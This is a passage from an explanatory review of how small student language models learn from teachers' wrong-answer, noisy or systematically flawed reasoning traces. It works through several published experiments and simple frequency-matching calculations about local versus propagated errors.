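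However, whether a step counts as sound depends on the standard. Misra and colleagues studied 601 wrong-answer traces from a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. In the equation with the wrong sign, for instance, none of the later lines is true of the original equation, but they still show how to simplify and solve one. That may be enough to teach the student if it mainly learns ways of working, as Yu and colleagues propose in their behavioural hypothesis.

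Weaker teachers provide another test, since their wrong traces probably contain fewer sound steps. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) introduces W2SR, a method that trains a strong student on a weaker teacher's traces. The teachers were small Qwen2.5 models already trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Each wrote one trace for each of the harder problems in the MATH training set. The table shows the students' average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA.

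| Student | Teacher | Before training | All traces | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher averaged 30.9%, so its student scored far higher even when every training trace had a wrong answer. But wrong-answer traces produced only 65% of the gain from right-answer ones for the smallest student and a little over 80% for the other two, compared with about 95% in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* describes the smallest student's result with wrong-answer traces as better than its result with all traces, but the paper reports a lower score for wrong-answer traces (43.8%) than for all traces (45.6%).

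An even weaker teacher, with half a billion parameters, solved only 32% of the MATH500 problems itself. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all of this teacher's traces lowered the student's score on those problems from 60.2% to 52.0% and barely changed its average over the five benchmarks, which went from 30.7% to 31.8%. Training on only the right-answer traces raised the average to 41.7%. Filtering also changes the number and difficulty of the problems, so the 10-point difference isn't purely an effect of errors. Still, it fits the idea that wrong-answer traces are useful when a competent teacher nearly solves the problem, and much less useful when the teacher is far from a solution.

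### Is it enough for the text to be familiar?

The starting losses in the table of flawed mixtures roughly measure closeness. A loss of 0.57 means a typical token probability of about 0.57, and a loss of 0.86 means about 0.42. The human solutions are clearly less familiar to Gemma-2-2B than anything the larger Gemma model wrote.

That could explain why model traces beat human ones, but it cannot explain the differences among model traces. Right-answer, wrong-answer and wholly flawed traces have nearly the same starting loss (0.57, 0.58 and 0.59), yet training on them gives accuracies of 23%, 19% and 8%. The Countdown results also suggest that familiar text is not enough if the reasoning is bad, since the right-answer and wrong-answer traces there came from a single teacher too.

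Chandra and colleagues tested closeness more directly by having Gemma-2-27B-IT rewrite the human solutions in its own words while keeping the logic and the answer. On MATH500, the rewritten solutions raised Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%. The larger student reached only 34% with the teacher's own right-answer traces. On MBPP, rewriting the human programs improved all three students, and Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 28% to 46%.

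These gains support the closeness account because the content stayed correct. But rewriting the mathematics barely changed the measured closeness. Perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, fell by about 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. The rewriting may instead have helped students present their answers. In the published example, the rewritten solution, unlike the human one, ends with a "Final Answer" line in the form the test prompt requests.

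Closeness to the student's own text does not seem to be decisive, because Gemma-2-2B did not learn best from traces it wrote itself. It scored 15% on MATH500 after training on its own wrong-answer traces, compared with 19% for wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT and 17% for human solutions. The two sets of wrong-answer traces were similar in size, with 7,044 and 6,076 examples. The difference between sources was less consistent for Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 20% after training on its own wrong-answer traces and 23% on its own right-answer traces, compared with 23% and 22% for those from Gemma-2-27B-IT.

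### Small students and strong teachers

Closeness might matter more for very small students. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems, keeping only traces with right answers. One comparison was between long traces with a lot of reflection from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another was between traces from Qwen2.5 teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

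| Student size | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. All of these traces had right answers, so the way a teacher reasons can change a small student's score by more than the few points that separate right-answer from wrong-answer traces in many experiments. The teacher's size has a weaker effect. It is clear for the smallest student, but at 1.5 billion parameters the difference is 0.8 points, about what solving one more problem on the 30-problem AIME would add to the average. At 3 billion parameters the effect disappears.

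The 3-billion-parameter row also tests the effect of closeness between teacher and student, because the small teacher, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was the same model as the student. Training the student on its own solutions gave 39.4%, and training it on solutions from a model 24 times its size gave 39.7%. Combining one part of the large teacher's traces with four parts of the small teacher's gave 45.8%. A similar mixture of long and short traces gave 45.9%. Traces that the student could have written itself are easy to imitate but contain little that is new, so the best training set may also need traces it couldn't have written.

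Small students may also pick up a style of reasoning that they cannot use well. When models were trained on long traces or traces from large teachers, the tokens whose ranking changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Li, Yue and colleagues found that the disadvantage of training on long traces was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than for a general model of the same size. They suggest that limited knowledge of the subject holds small students back. On this view, a student needs enough knowledge to fill in the steps that an unfamiliar style requires.

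W2SR provides more evidence that the kind of reasoning matters. A 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not been trained with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 67.2% on MATH500. A 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had learned to write out long reasoning raised it to 71.2%. The smaller teacher was less accurate than the larger one on some tests.

### When easier text makes a worse student

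A larger experiment found that a student model can learn less from traces it fits more easily. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces from two strong models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, and kept only those with right answers. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss-120b traces, but all four students scored higher on average after training on the gpt-oss-120b traces. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6%, compared with 49.5% after training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.5%, compared with 29.5%.

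More training did not close the gap, and neither did allowing three of the students longer answers. This loss is the level reached through training, while Chandra and colleagues measured loss at the start, so the two experiments measure closeness slightly differently. But under either measure, a low loss is a poor guide to what a student will gain.

Li, Xi and colleagues found part of the reason by looking at individual tokens. Both sets of traces had a similar loss on words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Thus". The DeepSeek-R1 traces contained many more routine, easily predicted tokens, which lowered their average loss but from which the student learned little. DeepSeek-R1 also proposed new approaches in 33.3% of its steps, against 22.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and often moved to another idea before working through the last one. A student trained on its traces picked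 up the same habit and sometimes returned to ideas that had already failed.

To see how much of this exploration was redundant, the researchers deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and trained new students. Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces lost very little accuracy and improved on some benchmarks, while those trained on gpt-oss-120b's lost more. Removing a few steps apparently does little harm when a trace has many redundant ones. An error in a long wrong-answer trace may also do little harm if the faulty step lies on a path that contributes little, though this experiment contained no wrong answers.

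Branching itself also seems harmful. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% after training on all the DeepSeek-R1 traces, 59.6% with the half that contained the fewest branching words, and 56.2% with the half that contained the most. Training on all but the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so the benefit did not come from shorter text.

### Do wrong traces prevent overfitting?

*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for wrong-answer traces, on tasks outside mathematics, the training subject. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, a mathematics dataset. The researchers discarded traces longer than 8,192 tokens and trained student models on about 3,600 right-answer traces, the same number of wrong-answer traces, or both sets together. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks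 of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Student | Mathematics, right-answer | Mathematics, wrong-answer | General, right-answer | General, wrong-answer | General, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
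| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

Students trained on wrong-answer traces outscored those trained on right-answer traces by an average of 12 points on the general benchmarks and by about 4 points on tests of planning and medical knowledge. Tian and colleagues argue that right-answer traces resemble one another, so a student quickly learns shortcuts that work only in mathematics, while the many kinds of failure in wrong-answer traces lead it to learn more general habits.

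They support this with the training loss. On right-answer traces, the loss fell faster early in training and dropped abruptly as each new pass through the data began, whereas on wrong-answer traces it fell more smoothly. The abrupt drops suggest memorisation, because each new pass shows the student the same texts again.

Tian and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Entropy in the students' own reasoning was about 36% higher after training on wrong-answer traces. These students used "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often and wrote fewer digits. They also solved more problems outside the training subject at least once when given between 4 and 32 attempts at each. The researchers take these results as a sign of broader exploration. But the students may just have copied the teacher's hesitant wording, which was more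 common in the wrong-answer traces. The results from DeepSeek-R1's students also show that hesitation isn't always useful.

A more serious problem with the wrong-answer set is that most of its traces may have been sound, if Gemini-2.5-Pro labeled them correctly. Tian and colleagues had the model label the main error in each trace. For 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces (71%), it attributed the error to the evaluation system, meaning that the reference answer was wrong or that the checking program had misread a correct answer.

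The second experiment used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and had a smaller share of such cases, 23%. Compared with right-answer traces, wrong-answer traces raised mathematics scores by only 2 points on average and planning and medical scores by 1.4. They lowered the average on the general benchmarks, which were now the training subject, by 2.4 points. The large advantage therefore appeared in the first experiment, where a smaller share of the wrong-answer traces contained real mistakes, but this isn't a clean comparison because the two experiments also differ in subject.

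The scores during training also fit poorly with overfitting. The students went through their data 20 times, so a student that was overfitting should have become worse on unfamiliar tasks as training continued. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.3% after 5 passes through the right-answer mathematics traces and 32.7% after 20. With wrong-answer traces, it scored 44.0% after 5 passes and 53.7% after 20. The gap was already large after 5 passes, and the student trained on right-answer traces did not decline afterwards. It could have overfitted during the first 5 passes, but the published scores don't show this.

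Answer format may account for some of the gap. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so it must usually have failed to give an answer the program could read. Training on right-answer mathematics traces lowered its score on ordinary MMLU from 66.5% to 42.0%, while training on wrong-answer traces lowered it only to 62.1%. The wrong-answer set may have contained a wider range of answer forms because the checker had trouble reading them. Counting each student's unreadable answers would test this.

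Adding the wrong-answer traces to the right-answer ones was enough to recover nearly all of the advantage on general tasks, as the last column of the table shows. Tian and colleagues then developed a way to get more from the combined set, called gain-based loss weighting, or GLOW. It gives more weight to examples that the student is learning slowly. After the first pass through the data, the weight of example i is

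wᵢ = α(1 − σ(βΔᵢ))

where Δᵢ is the fall in that example's loss since the previous pass, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α and β are settings that the researcher chooses. With α = 1 and β = 12, an example whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss has fallen by 0.1 gets about 0.23.

When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the mathematics data, GLOW raised its average in mathematics from 52.7% to 55.2% and its average on the general benchmarks from 65.6% to 67.3%, compared with ordinary training on the same mixture. In a separate test, the model was trained on GSM8K with or without GLOW and then given the same reinforcement learning, after which it scored 76.5% on MMLU with GLOW and 72.8% without it.

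GLOW weights training examples without using the answer labels. Tian and colleagues tracked which examples received the most weight in Qwen2.5-3B. Wrong-answer traces made up 75% to 80% of them early in training, but that share later fell towards half. The method therefore gives more weight to whatever the student has yet to learn, which can include right-answer traces.

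## Which errors do more damage: local slips or errors that carry forward?

Errors that carry forward do more damage than local slips, at least in the simple arithmetic tasks on which researchers have compared the two in small student models. A student model can tolerate a surprising amount of random local error, because the correct token is still the most common one at each point in the training data. It does much worse when an early mistake changes everything after it, or when the steps are individually correct but don't follow from one another.

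### What a student learns from inconsistent traces

Suppose that many training traces reach the same point, where a share e of them continue with a wrong token and the rest with the right one. If the student gives the wrong token probability p and the right token 1 − p, its average loss at that point is

L(p) = −e log p − (1 − e) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −e/p + (1 − e)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below e, zero at p = e, and positive above it, so the loss is smallest when the student makes the error as often as it appears in the training data. With e = 0.1, a student that assigns probability 0.1 to the wrong token has an average loss of 0.33. A more accurate student that assigns it probability 0.01 has a loss of 0.47, so further training would make that student err more often.

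As before, sampling reproduces the error at rate e, and greedy decoding avoids it as long as e is below one half. Lowering the temperature setting from 1 towards 0 shifts probability to the most likely token, until sampling becomes the same as greedy decoding.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this result. A model that minimises the loss on data from several experts reproduces the average of their behaviour, so under plain sampling it cannot beat the best of them. It can beat the best expert at a low temperature, because picking the most likely token works like a majority vote. In one of their cases, a single expert picks at random at a fixed rate and otherwise answers correctly, and a model trained on his answers always beats him at a low enough temperature.

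They tested the idea on chess with models of 50 million parameters. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The vote helps only if the errors differ, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) lists uncorrelated errors as a condition. If every player makes the same blunder in the same position, the majority is wrong, and a teacher's systematic errors would cause the same problem.

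Scattered errors can outnumber correct steps without becoming the most likely choice. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on synthetic word problems whose solutions contained false starts. These were local errors, because a marker retracted each false start and the solution then continued correctly. When each step in the training solutions had a 20% chance of a false start, the models made fewer than 0.3 false starts per problem, even on problems that needed more than 20 operations. When the chance was 50%, they made between 2 and 4.

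Their explanation is that there are usually more ways to go wrong than right. If a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and half the traces go wrong there, each correct continuation has a probability of 1/4 and each wrong one only 1/16. Decoding that favours likely tokens will then usually choose a correct continuation.

### Random digits

The same calculation predicts what happens when a researcher corrupts the numbers in correct traces. Suppose the researcher redraws 70% of the digits at random from 0 to 9. On average, one redraw in ten returns the original digit, so the correct digit has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each of the other nine digits has a probability of 0.07.

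| Share of digits redrawn | Correct digit | Each other digit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Greedy decoding picks the correct digit at every level below 100%, so an ideal student should lose almost no accuracy until that point. At 100%, no signal remains and accuracy should collapse. With sampling, however, the student gets a five-digit number entirely right less than 1% of the time even at the 70% level.

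This calculation assumes that the student can work out which digit belongs at each point, but in a corrupted trace the earlier digits are also unreliable. The student has to work from the question, or from whatever is still correct in the earlier lines. An earlier paper in the series by Ye and colleagues, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), found a related effect in models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, some of which contained mistakes. The models learned to switch between a correct mode and an incorrect one, so a mistake early in a string made further mistakes more likely.

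The calculation also assumes unlimited data. With a few thousand traces, a particular situation may come up only once or twice, and the student can memorise any error in those traces. Pretraining can have the opposite effect, because the student may already answer 15 for 7 + 8, and fine-tuning may stop long before it changes that answer.

### Local and propagated errors in traced arithmetic

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m (410 million parameters) on traces from a program doing arithmetic. For 5 + 6, the trace lists the two digits, their sum of 11, the result digit 1 and the carry 1, each on its own line. They trained the student models for ten passes over 20,000 examples per task and tested them on 1,000 problems.

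The tasks were addition of numbers with up to ten digits, a mixture of the four arithmetic operations, and finding the median of up to ten numbers. Compared with training on answers alone, training on clean traces raised accuracy from 97% to 100% on addition, from 60% to 96% on mixed arithmetic, and from 31% to 97% on medians.

Havrilla and Iyer then corrupted the traces in two ways. Their "static noise" changes digits after the program has finished, so later lines still follow from the original values and the errors stay local. Their "dynamic noise" changes numbers while the program is running, so it computes with the wrong values and the errors propagate. The table shows the results when every training trace was noisy. For local errors, the percentages are the chance that any one digit is changed. For propagated errors, they are the chance that any newly created number is changed.

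| Task | Local errors | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Perfect accuracy up to about 75%, then a sharp fall to zero | No useful accuracy above 50% |
| Mixed arithmetic | Accuracy falls earlier than on addition | No useful accuracy above 50% |
| Median finding | Little effect at 25%, then a fall to about half, and zero at 100% | Division by two unreliable above 30%, no useful accuracy above 50% |

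The addition result roughly matches the calculation's prediction for greedy decoding, with no loss and then a collapse. The exact threshold is uncertain because the paper puts the start of the fall at 75% in one passage and 80% in another. It reports complete failure at 90% but doesn't specify whether a changed digit's replacement can match the original. If it can't, all ten digits are equally common at exactly 90%, and the calculation predicts failure there. If it can, the correct digit still has a frequency of 0.19, against 0.09 for each other digit, so the student must have failed because of the corrupted context or the limited data.

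Students trained on answers alone were much more fragile. Their accuracy on addition fell linearly to zero as the share of noisy examples rose, and the number of wrong digits in each example made little difference. Greedy decoding should have protected them too if they had matched the frequencies in the data. They may have memorised the wrong answers instead, since they went through the data up to 100 times.

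Havrilla and Iyer attribute the advantage of traces to the student's ability to look back at several earlier lines, which limits the influence of a single wrong one. This explanation also fits the differences between tasks. An addition trace shows every carry, but a multiplication trace omits the working for the additions inside it. The student has to do these additions in one step, with fewer lines to check against, and most of the mistakes in mixed arithmetic occurred there. In median finding, most mistakes came from lists with an even number of entries, where the student has to average the two middle numbers. It could still sort a list and copy out the middle entry, so accuracy settled at about half.

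Local errors clearly do less damage than errors that carry forward (dynamic noise), but the comparison exaggerates the difference because traces with dynamic noise could also become much longer. Longer traces are harder to learn from, and some may have exceeded the student's limit of 2,048 tokens.

The two settings also produce different amounts of error. If half of all digits are changed, about half the digits at any point in the trace are still right. If each new number has a 50% chance of being changed and errors carry forward, a result that depends on four of those numbers is free of error in only about 6% of traces. The experiment therefore shows that introducing one propagated error does more damage than introducing one local error, which is useful to know when filtering data, but it doesn't show that a wrong token is more harmful because it was carried forward.

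### Why a later correct line limits the damage

The two flawed solutions to 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 show how a student might treat these errors differently. Both contain the wrong line 5 − 2x − 6 = 1. In the local version, the next line is 11 − 2x = 1. The wrong line would give −1 instead of 11, so the student has to work out the 11 from the original equation. This teaches it to rely less on the previous line, so it may still reach x = 5 if it later writes the wrong sign itself.

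In the propagated version, the next line, −1 − 2x = 1, follows from the wrong line. The student learns to rely on what it has just written, so a wrong sign in its own work leads to x = −1. The difference grows in longer solutions. A student that samples, and goes wrong on 10% of steps, completes eight steps without an error only 43% of the time, so it will usually miss the answer if every error carries forward. If it could always recover from earlier errors, only the last step would matter and it would be right 90% of the time.

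But the algebra after the wrong sign is valid in the propagated trace, whereas the local trace teaches a step that doesn't follow. If wrong signs are rare in the data and the student decodes greedily, it will get the sign right and can then use the sound algebra it learned from the propagated trace. This may be why wrong-answer traces from a competent teacher, whose errors often carry through to the answer, reduced accuracy so little in Yu and colleagues' experiments. But they sampled at temperature 1, so greedy decoding can't have helped their students.

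### Early errors and late errors in word problems

Misra and colleagues used GSM8K to test propagated errors on billion-parameter students. A program changed either the first or the last equation in a solution, then recalculated everything that depended on it. The researchers trained a separate student on each of the 360 combinations of these two positions, six types of error, three ways of pairing traces with answers, and ten levels of corruption.

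Corrupting the first equation lowered accuracy more than corrupting the last. This fits the results from traced arithmetic, since an error in the first equation can change every line after it, while an error in the last changes little except the answer. The averages include versions where the trace was correct and only the answer was wrong. Position should matter little in those versions, so the true difference is probably larger than the averages suggest.

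The pairing of traces with answers also mattered. Wrong traces with correct answers did the least damage, wrong traces with wrong answers did more, and correct traces with wrong answers did the most. Here, too, a correct final line limited the harm, even though nothing in the wrong trace led to it.

That last result reflects the test more than the student's reasoning. The scoring program checks only the final answer line, so a student that solves the problem correctly and then writes a different number, as its training examples did, scores zero. The worst of the 360 students scored about 0.04%, which is 43.57 percentage points below the 43.61% reached with clean data.

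Accuracy fell more slowly when the program replaced a number in an equation with a random one between 1 and 1,000 than it did with the other five types of error. Misra and colleagues don't explain the difference, but frequency matching may. Random replacements vary, so no single wrong number becomes common. Another type of error always swaps addition with subtraction and multiplication with division, so the wrong operator becomes the most likely one once more than half the traces contain that swap.

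For a swap like this, accuracy under greedy decoding would stay high until about half the data was corrupt and then collapse. Misra and colleagues saw a steady decline, which is closer to what sampling would produce. They presumably sampled, since their score allows two attempts at each problem. Averaging over many kinds of corruption could also have smoothed out a sudden drop.

### "Structure, not content"

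The best-known evidence that students tolerate wrong content comes from a much larger student. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about 80 times as many parameters as Pythia-410m. They used 4,618 long mathematics traces that reached the right answer, taken from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size. They altered these traces in several ways and trained a new student on each version.

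Before training, the student averaged 54.2% on four mathematics benchmarks. (The paper reports 56.7%, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.) The average rose to 66.3% after training on the unaltered traces, and to 63.1% after training on the same number of wrong-answer traces. The table gives the student's averages after training on the altered traces, with the share of digits, keywords or steps that the researchers changed.

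| Change to the traces | Part changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5 (20%), 64.2 (50%), 62.0 (70%) | 2.7 |
| Keywords such as "wait" removed | 62.3 (20%), 65.9 (50%) | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%), 57.2 (67%) | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%), 53.5 (67%) | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7 (33%), 52.0 (67%) | 44.5 |

Small differences in this table mean little. A difference of three problems on AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between right-answer and wrong-answer traces. Removing 20% of the keywords also appears to do more harm than removing all of them, but this is probably due to chance.

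The digit results follow the pattern that the calculation predicts for greedy decoding. Accuracy barely changes up to 70% corruption, then collapses to far below the student's starting accuracy, and when every digit was random, the student learned to write random digits.

Li and colleagues don't report how the student decoded its answers for these scores. In another experiment, where they sampled many answers per problem, they used a temperature of 0.5 and kept only the most likely tokens, up to 80% of the total probability. If they used the same settings here, a student that matched the frequencies in the 70% data would still get roughly one digit in fifteen wrong. With that error rate in solutions thousands of tokens long, it could hardly have scored 62%. So the student either decoded greedily or relied on arithmetic it already knew.

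Rearranging the steps did more harm, even though each step was left intact. For the shuffling test, another language model split the traces into steps at each backtrack, self-check or change of direction. Many steps therefore began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and shuffling often put one of these steps first. After training on the shuffled traces, the student began more than 92% of its responses this way, before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations it had never made.

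Frequency matching can also explain this. Greedy decoding protects against random digits because the right digit is still the most common, but it doesn't protect against shuffled steps because the most common opening is a step that belongs later. Replacing steps has a similar effect. A student trained on these traces would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1", or propose an alternative to an approach it had never described.

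Response length doesn't explain these losses. Students trained on fully shuffled traces averaged about 18,000 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 13,000 after training on unaltered traces. Replacing 67% of the steps barely changed the length on AIME, but the average score fell to 52.0%. Length may explain more of the damage from deletion. A student trained on the teacher's correct final write-ups, with every reasoning step deleted, wrote only about 600 tokens on AIME problems and scored lower than it had before training.

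The content of individual steps matters more than Li and colleagues conclude. They argue that students learn mainly from the structure of a trace, but making every digit random leaves that structure intact and still ruins the student's performance. In the experiment by Chandra and colleagues, traces with invented formulas at every step also did serious harm. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, had earlier found that benchmark scores depended strongly on the share of false answers and reasoning in the training data, and that later training on clean data did not fully restore the scores.

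The random digits are also purely local errors, because the teacher used the correct number in the lines that follow each altered one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that carry forward. Only the wrong-answer traces are likely to contain such errors, and those traces come from a capable teacher.

### Do the results hold for small students?

Li and colleagues trained seven other student models, of 7 to 27 billion parameters, on unaltered traces. Most improved, but by different amounts, and Llama-3.1-8B gained only slightly on one of the harder benchmarks. They did not repeat the altered-trace tests on any of these models. A smaller model starts out weaker at arithmetic, so fewer wrong digits might be enough to harm its performance.

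Yu and colleagues found a similarly small loss in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which supports the wrong-answer result for smaller students. The closest test for random digits used Pythia-410m, which tolerated about as much corruption in addition as the 32-billion-parameter student did in competition mathematics. But addition follows a fixed procedure, and the small student had 20,000 examples of it.

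Missing steps also harm smaller students, though the pattern is different. When Havrilla and Iyer deleted 75% of the lines from every addition trace, accuracy fell to about 60%. When they deleted all the lines and left only the answer, accuracy was 91%. They suggest that partial deletion leaves traces in so many different forms that the student can't recover the procedure.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports something similar for a 9-billion-parameter student trained to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks when trained with the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% when trained with none. Cutting each block of reasoning to 500 characters, about half the average length, gave 31.0%, and cutting it to 250 gave 26.8%. The paper suggests that the student learned to stop mid-thought. For these two students, an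 incomplete trace was worse than none. The larger student in the experiment by Li and colleagues did worst with every step deleted, but it still had the teacher's final write-up to learn from.

Other tests on small students measured accuracy only after reinforcement learning. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), students that began with wrong traces progressed almost the same way as those that began with correct ones. When the researchers paired each problem with a trace for a different problem, reinforcement learning barely helped. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to make 25% of the human-written reasoning wrong while keeping its pattern, and the final score was slightly higher than with the same amount of correct reasoning. These results agree with those of Li and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement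 learning may have removed differences between students before anyone measured them. In the experiment by Misra and colleagues, it repaired nearly all the damage.

*Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani, 2025) tested 23 models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary questions and answers, without reasoning traces. It too found that damaging the form of the text hurt accuracy more than damaging its content. When 25% of the training answers had their letters reversed, accuracy fell to nearly zero. When 25% were answers to unrelated questions, it stayed at about 80%.

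One of their results doesn't fit the frequency calculation. With 25% of the answers reversed, an ideal student would write backwards a quarter of the time under sampling and never under greedy decoding. These students wrote backwards almost every time, as judged by a language model.

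## When does a student copy a particular mistake of its teacher?

A student is most likely to copy a mistake that its teacher makes every time a recognisable situation comes up. The mistake can be the most common continuation in that situation, in which case even greedy decoding reproduces it. Copying also depends on the training method. In experiments on lists and database queries, students that trained on the teacher's text picked up its error quickly. Students that wrote their own text for the teacher to grade often didn't pick it up, if the grades were of one common type and the students almost never made the error to begin with.

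### Two teachers with the same error rate

Suppose two teachers each get the sign wrong in 5% of the brackets they expand. The first makes this error at random, while the second makes it always and only when a negative number multiplies the bracket, which happens in one bracket in twenty. For either teacher, a problem with ten brackets contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so someone who only counted errors would find the two equally reliable.

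Their students would differ. The table shows how likely a student is to get at least one sign wrong in ten brackets if it matches the frequencies in its training data.

| Test problem | Decoding | Teacher slips at random | Teacher follows a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary brackets | Sampling | 40% | 40% |
| Ten ordinary brackets | Greedy | 0% | 40% |
| Ten brackets with negative multipliers | Sampling | 40% | 100% |
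| Ten brackets with negative multipliers | Greedy | 0% | 100% |

If the teacher applies the wrong rule to more than half of the brackets with negative multipliers, a student that uses greedy decoding applies it to all of them.

Schoolteachers have long known errors of this kind. A child who thinks that 0.29 is larger than 0.3 because 29 is larger than 3 will probably get the next comparison of that sort wrong too. In 1978, Brown and Burton described how many of children's wrong answers came from a correct procedure with a small, consistent change, and used such descriptions to predict a child's next mistake. *MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of mathematical misconceptions for testing language models, follows their work.

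### Random errors against one false rule

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

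Krestnikov then measured how the model divided its probability between the correct solution and every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. Half the training solutions were correct, so a model that reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed the false rule. The shortfall below 50% means little, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter texts get more probability.

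The gap was wider under greedy decoding. The model solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. This is partly because the false rule always gave the same wrong solution to a problem, while random errors could give about 12 on average, so any one of them was unlikely to be the model's top choice.

A model also comes to prefer a false rule once most of its training solutions follow it. When 60% of the solutions followed the rule, the model rated the false solution above the correct one in 72% of comparisons. When 80% followed it, that figure rose to 90%. In a separate experiment, 80% of the solutions contained random errors, and the model still rated the correct solution above a wrong one in 76% of comparisons. The two experiments had different set-ups, so only the direction of the difference between them is reliable.

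The models did not learn every consistent error equally well. One false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct, and the models gave the correct solution 55.6% of the probability against it. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. These models also knew no arithmetic before they saw the contradictory solutions. A pretrained student already prefers the right sign, so training on a false rule would first have to overcome that preference.

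### Teaching the sign error on purpose

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on systematic algebra errors to imitate pupils with a particular misconception. They wrote a program that solves linear equations step by step, either correctly or with a chosen wrong rule. One of the wrong rules is the sign error from the earlier examples, which turns −A(Bx − C) into −ABx − AC. The student models were a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and Phi-4 and Qwen3 models with about 4 billion each.

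A student trained on one misconception learned it, but also applied it to equations where it didn't belong and solved fewer of those correctly. When correct examples made up as little as 25% of the training data, the student made the mistake on the intended equations and solved the others properly.

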